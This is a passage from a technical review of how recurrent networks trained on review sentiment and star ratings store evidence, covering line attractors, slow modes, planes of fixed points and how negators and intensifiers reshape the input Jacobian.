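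They calculated that, around a resting state at zero, the eigenvalues of a large random GRU's recurrent Jacobian fill a disc centred on z with radius (1 − z) × r × a, where r is the value of the reset gate and a is the strength of the recurrent weights. If r × a = 0.5 and z = 0.5, the eigenvalues have sizes between 0.25 and 0.75, so even the slowest mode has a time constant of only about 3.5 tokens. If z rises to 0.99, they all lie between 0.985 and 0.995, which gives time constants of about 66 to 200 tokens. Every direction in the hidden state is then slow, even though the network is untrained and has no line of fixed points.

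Away from zero, the gates can differ from unit to unit. If the weights that feed the update gates are large, nearly all the gates are close to 0 or 1. In the extreme case, the share of eigenvalues at exactly 1 equals the share of gates set to "keep", which is half if the gates have no bias either way. The forget gate of an LSTM has a similar effect.

Can and colleagues connect this result to the line attractors in sentiment networks, and describe marginal stability as a generic feature of networks with switch-like gates that control the rate of integration. This helps explain why gated networks can learn line attractors. But a random gated network may have many slow directions, whereas the trained Yelp LSTM has only a few, so training still has to make activity along most directions decay quickly and align a slow direction with the readout. Gates are also not necessary, since two of the vanilla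 RNNs formed a line without them.

Gates also complicate the search for fixed points. Rearranging the GRU's rule gives

new h − old h = (1 − z) × (c − old h)

A GRU unit's step is small if the unit is near its candidate value, as it would be close to a true fixed point, or if its update gate z is near 1. With z = 0.9999, a unit whose value differs from its candidate by 1 moves by only 0.0001, which is just at the threshold for an approximate fixed point. Can and colleagues note that the update gate doesn't affect where the true fixed points are. The same threshold can therefore be a stricter test for a vanilla RNN than for a GRU.

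### A curve attached to a true fixed point

In *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* (October 2025), Marraffa, Krause, Mante and Haller raise more general objections to the standard method. Researchers choose the threshold for slow points by hand. Linear approximations are valid around fixed points but not around slow points. Even around a true fixed point, a linear approximation cannot cover a region that contains several separate fixed points, because a linear system cannot have them.

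The threshold matters for the sentiment networks because a slow leaky integrator could pass the test. If its time constant is 1,000 tokens, a state that differs from the only true fixed point by 0.1 in a typical unit moves by about 0.0001 per unit at each step, which is at the threshold. A search would accept every state up to that distance along the slow direction, so a plot would show a line of "fixed points" where only one exists. The similar results at other thresholds make the shape of the curve more credible, but they don't show how many of its points are exact fixed points.

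Part of the objection to linearising at slow points is that the Hartman–Grobman theorem does not cover them, just as it does not cover the marginal points on a perfect line. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that the linear version matches the network's long-run behaviour there. One can still compute a Jacobian at any state, and the single-step error of around 10% is a fair measurement whether or not the chosen points are exactly at rest. But a time constant of 1,000 tokens at a slow point describes how a small displacement changes over the next few words, not where the state will be 1,000 words later.

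Marraffa and colleagues replace the collection of slow points with a single curve. They start from one true fixed point and find its slowest eigenmode. Under certain conditions on the eigenvalues, a unique smoothest curve passes through the fixed point in the direction of that mode, and a state that starts on the curve stays on it. Unlike the eigenvector, the curve can bend, so it remains meaningful far from the fixed point. (The general name for such curves and surfaces is spectral submanifolds.) The researchers then simulate the network and fit two polynomials to the results. One gives the shape of the curve in the full space of hidden states. The other gives the speed of the state along it:

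rate of change of η = a₁η + a₂η² + a₃η³ + a₄η⁴ + a₅η⁵

where η is the position along the curve. Wherever this speed is zero, the network has a fixed point.

They applied the method to the 100-unit network of Mante and colleagues, which decides according to either motion or colour. (Valerio Mante is an author of both studies.) With the evidence switched off, they found only one stable fixed point in the region the network visits. Two other stable points, one for each answer, lay outside that region. The supposed line attractor was a slow curve attached to the first point. The network's state moved quickly to the curve, then slowly along it towards that point.

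Constant evidence gave the curve a stable point for each answer and an unstable point between them that marked the boundary. Changing the strength of the evidence moved this boundary, and the state went to the answer on its side of the boundary. In one case the input pushed the state the wrong way along the curve, but the network still reached the correct answer because the state had started on the correct side. A model with one variable reproduced the behaviour of all 100 units, with a trajectory error of about 0.03.

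The researchers reached a similar conclusion about a ring attractor in the 2024 multitask network, which had to remember an angle. The slow ring contained one stable fixed point and one unstable point, joined by two paths. Given unlimited time, almost every remembered angle would end up at the stable point, but the network works because it has to answer long before then.

Only part of Marraffa and colleagues' explanation would carry over to a sentiment classifier, which they did not study. The moving boundary depends on evidence that stays constant during a trial, so that the input can act as a fixed parameter of the network, but a review supplies a different word at every step. Their method can also handle small, bounded changes in input, as they showed with random noise. A run of neutral words might meet that condition, but "amazing" or "horrible" is supposed to move the state a long way.

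The analysis without input would be easier to apply to the Yelp LSTM. It requires only one fixed point whose location is roughly known, and the LSTM's 500 candidates are an obvious place to look. But a single curve might not be enough, because the LSTM has two more modes that last about 100 tokens, whereas the decision network had one mode that was much slower than all the others. The method would also have to treat each word as a separate step, since Marraffa and colleagues wrote their equations for continuous time.

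If a single curve did suffice, its speed polynomial would show what kind of memory the LSTM has. A single stable zero would mean a slow leak, and two stable zeros with an unstable one between them would mean a slow latch. To tell these apart, one could feed the network a few positive words followed by several thousand neutral ones. The logit of a leaky network would gradually return to its resting value. If the positive words had carried the state past the unstable point, the logit of a latching network would instead settle at a fixed positive value.

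## How many dimensions the evidence takes up

Describing a network by its position on a single curve makes sense only if the network stores its evidence as a single number. Naiman and Azencot (2021), in *A Koopman Approach to Understanding Sequence Neural Models*, argue that one number is too few. They agree that the states of a sentiment network gather around a low-dimensional attracting set, but conclude that this set has more than one dimension and that its parts have different functions.

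### Fitting one matrix to the hidden states

The researchers trained a GRU with 256 units on IMDB reviews, and it labelled about 87% of the test reviews correctly. They then padded 64 test reviews with zeros to 1,000 tokens each and recorded the hidden state after every token.

Their method goes back to work by Bernard Koopman in 1931. A nonlinear system can become linear if one follows a well-chosen measurement of its state instead of the state itself. For instance, repeatedly squaring a positive number is nonlinear, but the number's logarithm doubles at each step, which is linear. An exact linear description generally needs infinitely many measurements, so researchers choose a finite set and accept an approximate fit.

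Naiman and Azencot use the principal components of the hidden states as their measurements. If the row vector g_t lists these components after t tokens, they choose the matrix C that minimises

Σ_t ‖g_t C − g_{t+1}‖²

where the sum also runs over the reviews. This is a linear regression of each state on the one before it. It needs no search for fixed points and no threshold for slowness, and one matrix covers every state the network visits.

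The drawback is that the formula leaves out the words, so C blends the effects of the old state and the new word, which the Jacobians J_rec and J_inp keep separate. Suppose a leaky integrator loses 2% of its total at each step, and every word of a positive review adds 0.02. Its total settles at 1, because 0.98 + 0.02 = 1. In a negative review, where every word subtracts 0.02, it settles at −1. Each settled state equals the one before it, so a regression on these states gives an eigenvalue of 1. This suggests unlimited memory, although the integrator's time constant is only about 50 tokens. An eigenvalue of C near 1 therefore shows that some feature of the state persists, but the text may be sustaining it.

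### Four slow modes

The fitted matrix had four eigenvalues larger than 0.99 in size. Two of them form a complex pair, so they share a time constant.

| Eigenvalue | Time constant | Steps until 1% is left | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9999 | about 10,000 tokens | about 46,000 | counting positive words |
| 0.9965 | about 285 tokens | about 1,300 | counting positive words |
| 0.9942 ± 0.0035i (two modes) | about 172 tokens | about 790 | counting negative words |

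Naiman and Azencot measure memory by the number of steps it takes for a mode to decay to 1% of its initial size, which is 4.6 times the mode's time constant. On this measure, all four modes last about 800 steps or more, and fewer than 2% of IMDB reviews are that long. Naiman and Azencot contrast the four modes with the single dominant one that Maheswaranathan and colleagues found in 2019.

Part of this contrast comes from how slow modes are counted. A cut-off of 0.99 corresponds to a time constant of about 100 tokens, roughly that of the Yelp LSTM's second and third modes. Under the same rule, that LSTM could therefore have up to three slow modes. By the 1% measure, its two weaker modes would last about 460 tokens, longer than most reviews.

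A mode can also be slow without being a dimension of an attractor. The complex pair has a time constant of 172 tokens, so only 36% of a word's effect remains after 175 more words. It decays too fast to weight the beginning and end of a long review equally. Of the four modes, only the one at 0.9999 would hold its value almost perfectly.

Even that mode may have little to do with sentiment. The formula for C has no constant term, and the published method does not subtract the average state first. If the average state is far from zero, the matrix must have an eigenvalue close to 1 to reproduce it from one step to the next. One slow mode could then represent what all the reviews have in common.

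Padding makes this more likely. A 300-word review padded to 1,000 tokens contributes 700 steps without words, all weighted equally with the others in the regression. If the padding comes before the text, the network has settled into the same resting state for every review by the time the first word arrives, so the regression fits hundreds of copies of that state. If the padding comes after the text, the extra steps show how the network holds its final total when no words arrive, which is closer to what a time constant should measure. But a network trained this way may have to hold its total for hundreds of empty steps before classifying, so it would need a longer memory than the reviews require. Refitting C to the real words alone would show how much the result depends on padding.

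### Separate tallies for praise and complaint

The proposed roles rest on two kinds of evidence. Naiman and Azencot passed only the part of the state in the first two modes through the network's readout, then did the same with the part in the complex pair. On all 64 reviews, positive and negative alike, the first part gave an output below 0.5 and the second an output above 0.5. This test does not establish that either part counts anything. Separate tallies of positive and negative words would explain the outputs, because neither tally can fall below zero, but so would a constant offset in each part.

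They also shaded the words in reviews by the size of the state's component in each pair of modes. The component in the first pair grew at words such as "amazing" and "special", and the one in the second pair grew at "mess", "waste" and "muddled". This is better evidence for separate tallies, and they report the same pattern across the whole test set. However, a "good" in the positive example had no visible effect.

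To study phrases, they gathered reviews containing "not bad" or "not good" and looked at other eigenvectors. The component along the eighth eigenvector was large at "not bad", "terribly wrong" and "quite ok", which fits Maheswaranathan and Sussillo's finding that modifier words push the state in directions of their own. The shading shows only the component's size, not its sign, so we can't tell from it whether this mode distinguishes praise such as "not bad" from a complaint such as "terribly wrong".

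Naiman and Azencot then test how well C reproduces the network. They apply C to each true state to predict the next one and pass the prediction through the readout. The resulting labels match the network's own on more than 99% of the test set, and Naiman and Azencot take this as justification for replacing F with C. This is an easy test, because one more word seldom changes the label of a whole review. Using the previous state as the prediction, without any matrix, might do nearly as well.

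The error in the predicted states was 0.095, measured using squared lengths. Its square root, about 0.31, can be compared with the 10% error of the linearised Yelp LSTM. A larger error for C is unsurprising because only the linearised LSTM is given the next word, but it still shows that C leaves out much of what happens at each step. C could not replace the network on any review, because every review starts from the same hidden state and a model that never receives the words would give them all the same label.

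The analysis gives a reason to look for a second dimension in binary sentiment networks, but does not quite demonstrate one. If a network did keep separate tallies, P for positive evidence and N for negative, its state would encode both P − N and P + N. The label depends only on the difference. The sum measures how emotive the review was, which separates a furious or delighted review from a lukewarm one. A network that has to predict star ratings could use the sum.

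### Star ratings spread the evidence over a plane

Aitken and colleagues trained networks to predict the star ratings of Yelp and Amazon reviews. The Yelp data had 130,000 training reviews for each of the five ratings. They also made an easier version of the task by keeping only reviews with one, three or five stars. Each network has one readout vector per rating and predicts the rating with the highest logit.

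When networks were trained to predict star ratings, their hidden states spread over a plane rather than along a line ordered from one star to five. For the five-star Yelp network, two principal components held more than 98% of the variance in the hidden states, and the approximate fixed points also lay in a plane. Two eigenmodes lasted about as long as a review, with a clear gap between them and the faster ones, and both lay almost entirely within the plane. Networks trained on three ratings gave the same results. The state's position in the plane almost completely determined the predicted rating.

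To find out what the second dimension stores, the researchers plotted how individual words move the state. "Horrible" moved it in a different direction from "poor", so no number of "poor"s would add up to a "horrible". On a line, two negative words could differ only in how far they move the state. The two dimensions seemed to correspond roughly to sentiment (good or bad) and intensity (strong or mild), and "okay" counted as evidence for a middling rating rather than as no evidence.

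Aitken and colleagues built this idea into a toy language in which every word has a sentiment score and an intensity score:

| Word | Sentiment | Intensity |
|---|---|---|
| awesome | 2 | 1 |
| good | 1 | −0.5 |
| okay | 0 | −2 |
| bad | −1 | −0.5 |
| awful | −2 | 1 |
| neutral | 0 | 0 |

They added up both scores over a phrase and assigned the rating by a fixed rule. One "awful" gives (−2, 1), which is strongly negative and gets one star. Two "bad"s give (−2, −1), which has the same sentiment but low intensity, so the rating is two stars. Ten "bad"s would also get two stars. Adding mild praise can lower a rating. "Awesome" alone gets five stars, while "awesome" followed by three "good"s totals (5, −0.5) and gets four.

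Networks trained on this language closely resembled those trained on real reviews. But the researchers designed the language after seeing how words moved the state in the review-trained networks, so the resemblance is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be. Their simpler language of "good", "bad" and "neutral", in which the total alone determines the rating, provides a more informative comparison. In networks trained on it with three ratings, the fixed points lay mostly along a bent line, with a small two-dimensional region near the middle. With five ratings, they filled much more of a plane. So a network may use a second dimension even when the task supplies only one score. But individual words did not move the state as they did in the review-trained networks, which the researchers take as further evidence that real ratings depend on two quantities.

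### Predicting the dimension from word counts

One can estimate the number of dimensions from the training reviews, without training a network. Aitken and colleagues counted how often each word appears in reviews of each rating, giving each word a list of five counts. A word that is much more common in one-star reviews than elsewhere is evidence for one star. They then applied latent semantic analysis, which uses a singular value decomposition to find a few basic patterns whose combinations reproduce the lists as closely as possible.

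Five ratings could require several patterns, but in practice the lists for different words are related. A word that is common in one-star reviews tends to be fairly common in two-star reviews as well. Suppose that two patterns are enough, a slope (−2, −1, 0, 1, 2) that rises with the rating and a U shape (2, −1, −2, −1, 2) that favours the extremes. If we use the toy scores for sentiment and intensity as the amounts of slope and U, the words get these invented amounts of evidence:

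| Word | 1 star | 2 stars | 3 stars | 4 stars | 5 stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| awful | 6 | 1 | −2 | −3 | −2 |
| bad | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | −0.5 | −3 |
| okay | −4 | 2 | 4 | 2 | −4 |
| good | −3 | −0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| awesome | −2 | −3 | −2 | 1 | 6 |

This explains the difference between "horrible" and repeated "poor". Repeating a word multiplies every entry in its row by the same number, so the largest entry stays the largest. Six "bad"s provide as much evidence for one star as a single "awful", but they provide even more for two stars.

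The table has five columns, but a network needs only two dimensions to reconstruct all five sums, one storing the total amount of slope and the other the total amount of U. In the real star-rating data, two patterns accounted for more than 95% of the variance, which agrees with the planes that the networks formed.

When the classes have no natural order, the same reasoning usually gives one dimension fewer than the number of classes. Adding the same amount to every logit does not change which is highest, so a network with N classes needs to store only N − 1 differences. Aitken and colleagues found triangles of fixed points for three news topics and tetrahedra for four, and checked the rule on toy data with up to ten classes. If several labels can apply to the same text, the overall level of evidence matters too, and a network that tagged comments with "admiration", "approval", both or neither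 used two dimensions, not one. Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2024), in *Interpretation of the Intent Detection Problem as Dynamics in a Low-dimensional Space*, tested the rule on requests to a voice assistant with seven intents. The rule predicts six dimensions, but a GRU with 16 units used five, and the number varied with the size of the network. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* reports four or five for networks with 20 units, and nine instead of fifteen on a set of airline enquiries with 16 intents. Both studies count the components needed to reach 95% of the variance, which can miss a direction that matters only for a rare class. This is a concern for the airline data, where nearly three quarters of the enquiries have the same intent. The network also never learned some of the rare intents, so it did not need dimensions to separate them.

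For two classes, the rule gives one dimension, whatever the words are. Evidence for "positive" is equally strong evidence against "negative", so each word needs only one weight. A line is therefore the smallest solution to binary sentiment classification, but a network can still use more dimensions than it needs.

### How training pressure adds and removes dimensions

Whether a network keeps spare dimensions depends partly on regularisation. Aitken and colleagues added a penalty proportional to the sum of the network's squared weights to the training objective. A large penalty favours networks that do the task with small weights.

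As the penalty on star-rating networks increased, accuracy mostly fell gradually but dropped sharply at a few penalty values. The first two drops coincided with a loss of dimensions. At the first, the plane collapsed to a line. A GRU trained on Amazon reviews with a strong penalty kept a single score, stored by one slow eigenmode, and divided the line into sections for the five ratings. A line can therefore support five ratings, though less accurately than a plane.

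At the second drop, the line collapsed to a point, and no eigenmode lasted as long as an average review. The networks still did better than chance, but the researchers could not explain how.

With very small penalties, the fixed points instead extended into more than two dimensions, and the networks outperformed bag-of-words models. Their accuracy fell when the researchers shuffled the words of a review, so they were using word order. As the penalty rose, the networks lost this ability before anything else, and then did equally well on shuffled and unshuffled text. Even in the networks that used word order, the top two components were nearly enough to separate the ratings. The extra dimensions seem to refine a running total that the network still keeps in the plane.

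In a network for four news topics, a stronger penalty flattened the tetrahedron into a square. Word statistics influenced the arrangement, and the topics that the training texts contrasted most often tended to end up at opposite corners. Across 30 training runs, "Sports" was opposite "Business" in 26 and opposite "Sci/Tech" in the other four. Evidence for "Sports" was most negatively correlated with evidence for "Business" (−0.81), followed by "Sci/Tech" (−0.61).

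These results suggest a way to reconcile the single line with Naiman and Azencot's four modes. Two binary sentiment networks could both classify by the difference between positive and negative evidence, while the one trained with a weaker penalty also kept some other information that faded faster. Training the same GRU with a range of penalty strengths and counting its slow modes each time would test this.

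### Small changes to the weights

Training may also favour few dimensions without any penalty. Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues (2020), in *The interplay between randomness and structure during learning in RNNs*, studied how training alters a network's weights. They write the final weight matrix as

W = W₀ + ΔW

where W₀ holds the random weights from before training and ΔW the changes. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions it can respond to. A rank-one matrix, for instance, responds to one direction of the hidden state and always pushes in one direction.

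They trained a two-layer LSTM with 256 units per layer to classify the sentiment of film reviews, then replaced ΔW with approximations of decreasing rank. Ten directions were enough to recover the final accuracy if the random weights stayed in place. When they approximated all of W instead, they needed more than half of its 256 directions to come close to that accuracy.

In networks trained on three tasks from neuroscience, the researchers shuffled the entries of the random matrix W₀ and kept the learned changes ΔW as they were. Performance fell sharply unless the random weights had been very weak, so the learned changes depended on the particular random matrix they were added to. The researchers did not report this test for the sentiment LSTM.

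A simplified linear network shows why the changes have low rank. It has one input vector m and one readout vector w. With B = (I − W₀)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix, the first change that training makes is proportional to

Bᵀ w mᵀ Bᵀ

This is a column vector multiplied by a row vector, so it has rank one even though W₀ has full rank. A second direction appears only later in training, when the network has nearly solved the task, and it remains small.

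One such change is also enough to create a line attractor in a linear network. Let the change be u vᵀ. A state r is a fixed point without input if (W₀ + u vᵀ) r = r, which rearranges to

r = B u (vᵀ r)

Multiplying both sides by vᵀ shows that a nonzero solution exists if vᵀ B u = 1. Every multiple of B u is then a fixed point, and these points form a line. If all the other modes decay, the line attracts nearby states. B depends on the random weights, so the direction of the line depends on them as well as on the learned change.

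A rank of ten is therefore more than a single line requires, but the sentiment LSTM does not necessarily store ten quantities. An LSTM also has to learn how its gates respond to words, and Schuessler and colleagues approximated the weights of both layers at once. The extra directions could support other slow modes and help process phrases such as "not bad".

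## How negation and intensifiers change the count

To score "not bad" correctly, a network has to store the "not" until "bad" arrives, so that "bad" raises the total instead of lowering it. Modifier words such as "not" change the effect of later words, while valence words such as "good" and "awful" carry sentiment by themselves. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo worked out how trained networks process modifier words.

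A linear network could not use one word to change the effect of the next. If the update were h_t = A h_{t-1} + B x_t, with fixed matrices A and B, then "bad" would push the state by the same amount, B x_t, after "not" as after any other word, because the input Jacobian would be B at every state. In networks that handle modifiers, the input Jacobian varies with the state, so a modifier can change the effect of the next word by moving the state.

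An invented network with two numbers shows the idea. Let s be the running total and m a second number that is normally zero. At each word,

new s = s + (1 + m) v

new m = 0.8 m + u

where v is the word's valence and u is its push on m. "Not" has u = −2, "extremely" has u = +1, and every other word has u = 0. When m is zero, "good" (v = 1) raises the total by 1. Directly after "extremely", m is 1 and "good" raises the total by 2. Directly after "not", m is −2 and "good" lowers the total by 1. If the score depends only on s, neither modifier affects it until a valence word arrives. The states with m = 0 form a line attractor. A modifier pushes the state off this line, and the state returns as m shrinks by a fifth at each word.

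### A toy language with two modifiers

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo first looked for this kind of mechanism in a GRU they trained on a toy language. Its valence words had whole-number values from −2 to 2, for example "awful" (−2), "bad" (−1), "the" (0), "good" (1) and "awesome" (2). The intensifier "extremely" doubled the value of the next word, and the negator "not" reversed the sign of the next four. They generated each review by drawing 50 words at random and trained the network to output the correct running total after every word.

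In "not the the good", the negator has to survive two neutral words before it has anything to reverse. Adding "bad bad" to the end shows when it expires:

| Word | Value by itself | Value counted | Running total | Words still to be reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not | none | none | 0 | 4 |
| the | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| the | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| good | +1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| bad | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| bad | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

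The total stays at zero for the first three words, whether they are "not the the" or "the the the". To distinguish the two, the network needs to store something else that doesn't affect the output.

The trained GRU stored it off the line. A valence word moved the state along the line, while a modifier pushed it away to a new state, h_mod. The state stayed off the line for one step after "extremely" and for four steps after "not", which matches the rules of the language. At h_mod the input Jacobian was different, so the next valence word x changed the output by about

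w · J_inp(h_mod) x

instead of its usual w · J_inp(h*) x, where h* is a state on the line. This linear estimate came to about 92% of the full network's output on average. The approximation is linear only in the incoming word. The researchers computed the Jacobian at the displaced state itself, because a linear approximation made around the line would have missed the difference.

"Extremely" pushed the state mainly along an eigenmode that decayed very fast, and "not" pushed it mainly along a rotating pair of eigenmodes with complex eigenvalues. One likely reason for the rotating pair is that a single decaying mode loses the same fraction of its strength at every step, so it can't stay at full strength for four words and then vanish. A rotating pair can come closer to that. When the researchers removed the relevant modes from h_mod, the modifier lost its effect.

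A network trained on Yelp reviews has no running totals to learn from, and nobody tells it which words are modifiers.

### Finding the modifiers in Yelp reviews

For real text, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo analysed the network that performed best on Yelp, also a GRU. They tested it informally on short reviews. The logit was positive after "This movie is awesome. I like it." and higher when they inserted "extremely" and "definitely". The network also responded correctly when they negated both sentences.

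To find the modifiers without choosing them by hand, they used the property they had seen in the toy network. They placed the state at a point h* on the line, fed in one word to reach h_mod, and computed

ΔJ_inp = J_inp(h_mod) − J_inp(h*)

This matrix describes how the word changes the processing of whatever comes next. Its size is its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The researchers calculated this norm for the 10,000 most common words in the dataset. Most words changed the Jacobian very little, and a few changed it a lot. They counted any word with a norm above 0.1 as a modifier. They describe this threshold as arbitrary but report that their results aren't particularly sensitive to it.

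The list included expected modifiers such as "not", "never", "very" and "definitely", but also "zero", "two", "worst" and "poisoning". Some of the unexpected entries may be real modifiers, since ordinary nouns, verbs and adjectives can work like negation. *Towards Bootstrapping a Polarity Shifter Lexicon* (Schulder and Wiegand, 2017) gives the examples "fail", "downfall" and "devoid". "Peter failed to pass the exam" means much the same as "Peter did not pass the exam". "Zero" also clearly matters in reviews, where "zero stars" and "five stars" are opposite verdicts that share the word "stars".

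"Poisoning" is harder to explain. In restaurant reviews it presumably follows "food", and a mention of food poisoning largely establishes that the review is negative, so the network may have learned to weigh the following words differently. But the norm isn't enough to confirm this. Each word enters the network as a vector with a single 1, so the input Jacobian has one column for every word in the vocabulary, and the norm adds up changes in all of them. A word could pass the threshold by changing how the network processes words that hardly ever follow it, or by changing how inputs move the state in directions that don't affect the score.

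### Reading a modifier's barcode

To see what a modifier does to the score, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo compute what they call its barcode. For a modifier that takes the state to h_mod and a probe word x, the barcode value is

w · ΔJ_inp x

A modifier's barcode is a side-by-side plot of the extra change in the logit that each probe word causes because it follows the modifier. Because the vocabulary has 90,000 words, the barcode uses only 200 probes, the 100 most positive and 100 most negative words according to a separately trained bag-of-words model.

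The barcode of "the" is close to zero for every word, so a word has about the same effect after "the" as it has when the network starts on the line. The barcode of "extremely" is positive for positive words and negative for negative words, so both kinds count for more. The barcode of "not" has the opposite pattern, so "not" lowers the contribution of words such as "amazing" and raises that of words such as "awful".

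A barcode gives the change in a word's effect, so we have to add it to the word's normal effect to see whether "not" reverses the word or only weakens it. Suppose "amazing" normally raises the logit by 0.5. Barcode values of −0.3 and −0.8 are both negative, but the first would leave "not amazing" at +0.2, still mildly positive, while the second would bring it to −0.3.

The barcode also measures the logit immediately after the probe word, when part of the change may still fade. Replacing w with ℓ_1, the left eigenvector of the slow mode, would give the lasting change. The two measures could differ substantially for a particular word, since valence words in this GRU have a larger immediate effect than lasting effect.

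### Two directions that fade within a few words

Each modifier has its own h_mod, and in principle each could push the state in a different direction. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo applied PCA to these states for all the modifiers, keeping only directions at right angles to the line attractor. Two components accounted for 96.2% of the variance, and they call the space spanned by these components the modifier subspace.

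Negators such as "not" and "never" lie in one part of this plane and intensifiers such as "extremely" and "very" in another. So unlike the toy network, this network doesn't have separate mechanisms for negation and emphasis. It starts every review from a learned state that also lies off the line in this plane and has a barcode similar to an intensifier's.

The barcodes of the two components look broadly alike, but the components fade at different rates. To measure this, the researchers fed the network a modifier followed by padding tokens, which contain no words, and tracked the state as it returned to the line. The mean time constants were 2.6 tokens for one component and 4.3 for the other, with some spread from modifier to modifier. If the decay is exponential, these means imply:

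| Tokens after the modifier | Left with time constant 2.6 | Left with time constant 4.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 79% |
| 5 | 15% | 31% |
| 10 | 2% | 10% |
| 20 | under 0.1% | 1% |

Two rates might be useful because some modifiers come further than others from the words they affect. A number normally comes right before "stars", so its effect can fade quickly, but "not" may come several words before the word it negates, so its effect has to last longer. Consistent with this, "zero" and "five" push the state only along the faster component, and "stars" has a strong barcode value on that component but not on the slower one.

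From these time constants, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo conclude that the scope of a modifier, the stretch of text it affects, lasts for "tens of tokens". That is hard to reconcile with their own numbers, by which only 1% of even the slower component remains after 20 tokens. Elsewhere in the study, they say the state returns to the line within 5 to 10 steps and describe the scope as "a few words", which fits the measurements much better.

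A modifier stops reversing words well before its effect disappears. In the invented network with s and m, which has a time constant of about 4.5 tokens, "good" counts as −1 directly after "not", −0.6 with one neutral word in between, and −0.28 with two. It counts as almost exactly zero with three words in between and +0.34 with five. So even if "not" fully reverses the next word, it reverses only about the first three words after it and weakens later ones.

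Two studies of human language that the researchers cite in support of the longer scope also point to a short one. Strohm and Klinger (2018), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Role of Amplifiers, Downtoners, and Negations*, studied emotion words in 1,000 tweets that one of them had annotated by hand. They tested a simple rule that treats the next n words after a modifier as modified, stopping early at a punctuation mark or a word such as "but". The best value of n was 2. They had expected a larger number because an earlier study of negation on Twitter had found 3.8, and they suggest that the difference may arise because they considered only emotion words.

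This two-word rule also did better than a method that used the sentence's grammatical structure. For negators, it scored 90.7 on F1, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, while the grammatical method scored 86.2. Missing punctuation hurt the grammatical method. A short fixed window is therefore a decent substitute for grammar in informal text, which may be why a memory that fades over a few words works well enough for a GRU.

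The other study the researchers cite, *Lexicon-Based Methods for Sentiment Analysis* (Taboada, Brooke and colleagues, 2011), describes a program that scores a text using dictionaries and hand-written rules. It searches backwards from each sentiment word for a negator, without a fixed window, and continues only while the words it passes are on a list it may skip, such as "a" and "is". Taboada and colleagues also tried searching back to the start of the clause, which catches more distant negators, as in "I don't think this will be a problem", where five words separate "don't" from "problem". By that point the GRU's faster component would be down to 15% and its slower one to 31%, so the network would probably still count "problem" as a complaint, though a weaker one.

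### A formula for the modified weights

The barcodes and the modifier subspace suggest a compact description of the whole mechanism, which Maheswaranathan and Sussillo write as

J_inp(h_mod) ≈ J_inp(h*) + Σ_p [(h_mod − h*) · m_p] A_p

Each m_p is a direction in the space of hidden states, and each A_p is a fixed matrix of the same shape as the input Jacobian. The expression in square brackets is a number that measures how far the modifier has pushed the state in the direction m_p. The formula adds more of A_p when the push is larger. As the state returns to the line, this number falls to zero and the Jacobian returns to normal.

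The formula is bilinear, which means that it is linear in the displacement and linear in the incoming word but contains their product. It has the same form as the most important term that the linearised network of the line attractor account leaves out. If we let the input Jacobian vary in proportion to the displacement, calculus gives one matrix for every unit in the network:

J_inp(h) ≈ J_inp(h*) + Σ_i (h_i − h*_i) ∂J_inp/∂h_i

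A network with hundreds of units could use hundreds of these matrices in independent ways. The researchers found that very few combinations of them are enough. They fitted the formula to the actual Jacobians of the modifier words with one, two and three terms:

| Terms | Share of the variation in the input Jacobian |
|---|---|
| 1 | 83% |
| 2 | 96% |
| 3 | 98% |

In the one-term version, every modifier changes the Jacobian by some multiple of a single matrix A. "Extremely" would have a positive multiple and "not" a negative one, so negation would be intensification with the opposite sign. This version captures 83% of the variation, which helps explain why both kinds of modifier share a subspace. The remaining terms allow for differences such as the separate treatment of "stars".

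The percentages somewhat overstate how well the formula works, because the researchers fitted and evaluated it on the same set of modifiers. The formula needs only two or three numbers to describe a modifier, but each A_p has as many entries as the full Jacobian, so the formula still contains a separate learned value for every word that the modifier might affect.

### Does "not" reverse a word or shift it?

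These separate values bear on an old question about negation. The obvious rule is that "not" reverses the sign of the next word's score. Taboada and colleagues argue that it instead moves the score towards the opposite pole by a fixed amount. They rate words from −5 to +5 and use a shift of 4:

| Word | Rating | With "not", reversed | With "not", shifted by 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| excellent | +5 | −5 | +1 |
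| good | +3 | −3 | −1 |
| sleazy | −3 | +3 | +1 |
| terrible | −5 | +5 | −1 |

If negation reversed a word's score, "not excellent" would be as harsh as "atrocious", which is wrong. Shifting the score toward the opposite sign instead makes "not excellent" faintly positive, and more positive than "not good". "Not sleazy" is then only faint praise, and "not terrible" is still slightly negative.

Shifting and reversal work about equally well for classifying whole reviews. Across four collections of reviews, their program labelled 78.74% correctly with shifting and 78.37% with reversal. Errors on individual phrases tend to have little effect on a long sum, so a review classifier's accuracy isn't a sensitive test of how it treats "not".

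Ratings of single phrases are a better test. Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2014), in *An Empirical Study on the Effect of Negation Words on Sentiment*, used 2,261 negated phrases from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. People had rated each phrase, both with and without its negator, on a scale from 0 to 1. On the 416 phrases held back for testing, the average error against the human ratings was 0.148 for reversal, 0.145 for a constant shift and 0.280 for random guessing. So both rules capture something about negation, but shifting is barely more accurate than reversal.

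The larger improvements came from distinguishing between words. Allowing a different shift for each negator, and for positive and negative phrases, reduced the error to 0.139. "Is never", for example, shifted ratings by 0.26 on average, and some other negators shifted them significantly less. A neural network that also used the words in the negated phrase had an error of 0.110. Memorising the phrases that occurred in the training data, and using the best shifting rule for the rest, gave an error of 0.122.

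Maheswaranathan and Sussillo list it as one of the points on which their networks agree with linguistics that negation is better modelled as an additive effect than as a multiplicative one, and they cite Zhu and colleagues for this. The difference between 0.145 and 0.148 is thin support. The bilinear formula doesn't settle the matter either. Multiplying it by the readout and a word x gives

effect of x after a modifier ≈ b(x) + Σ_p a_p c_p(x)

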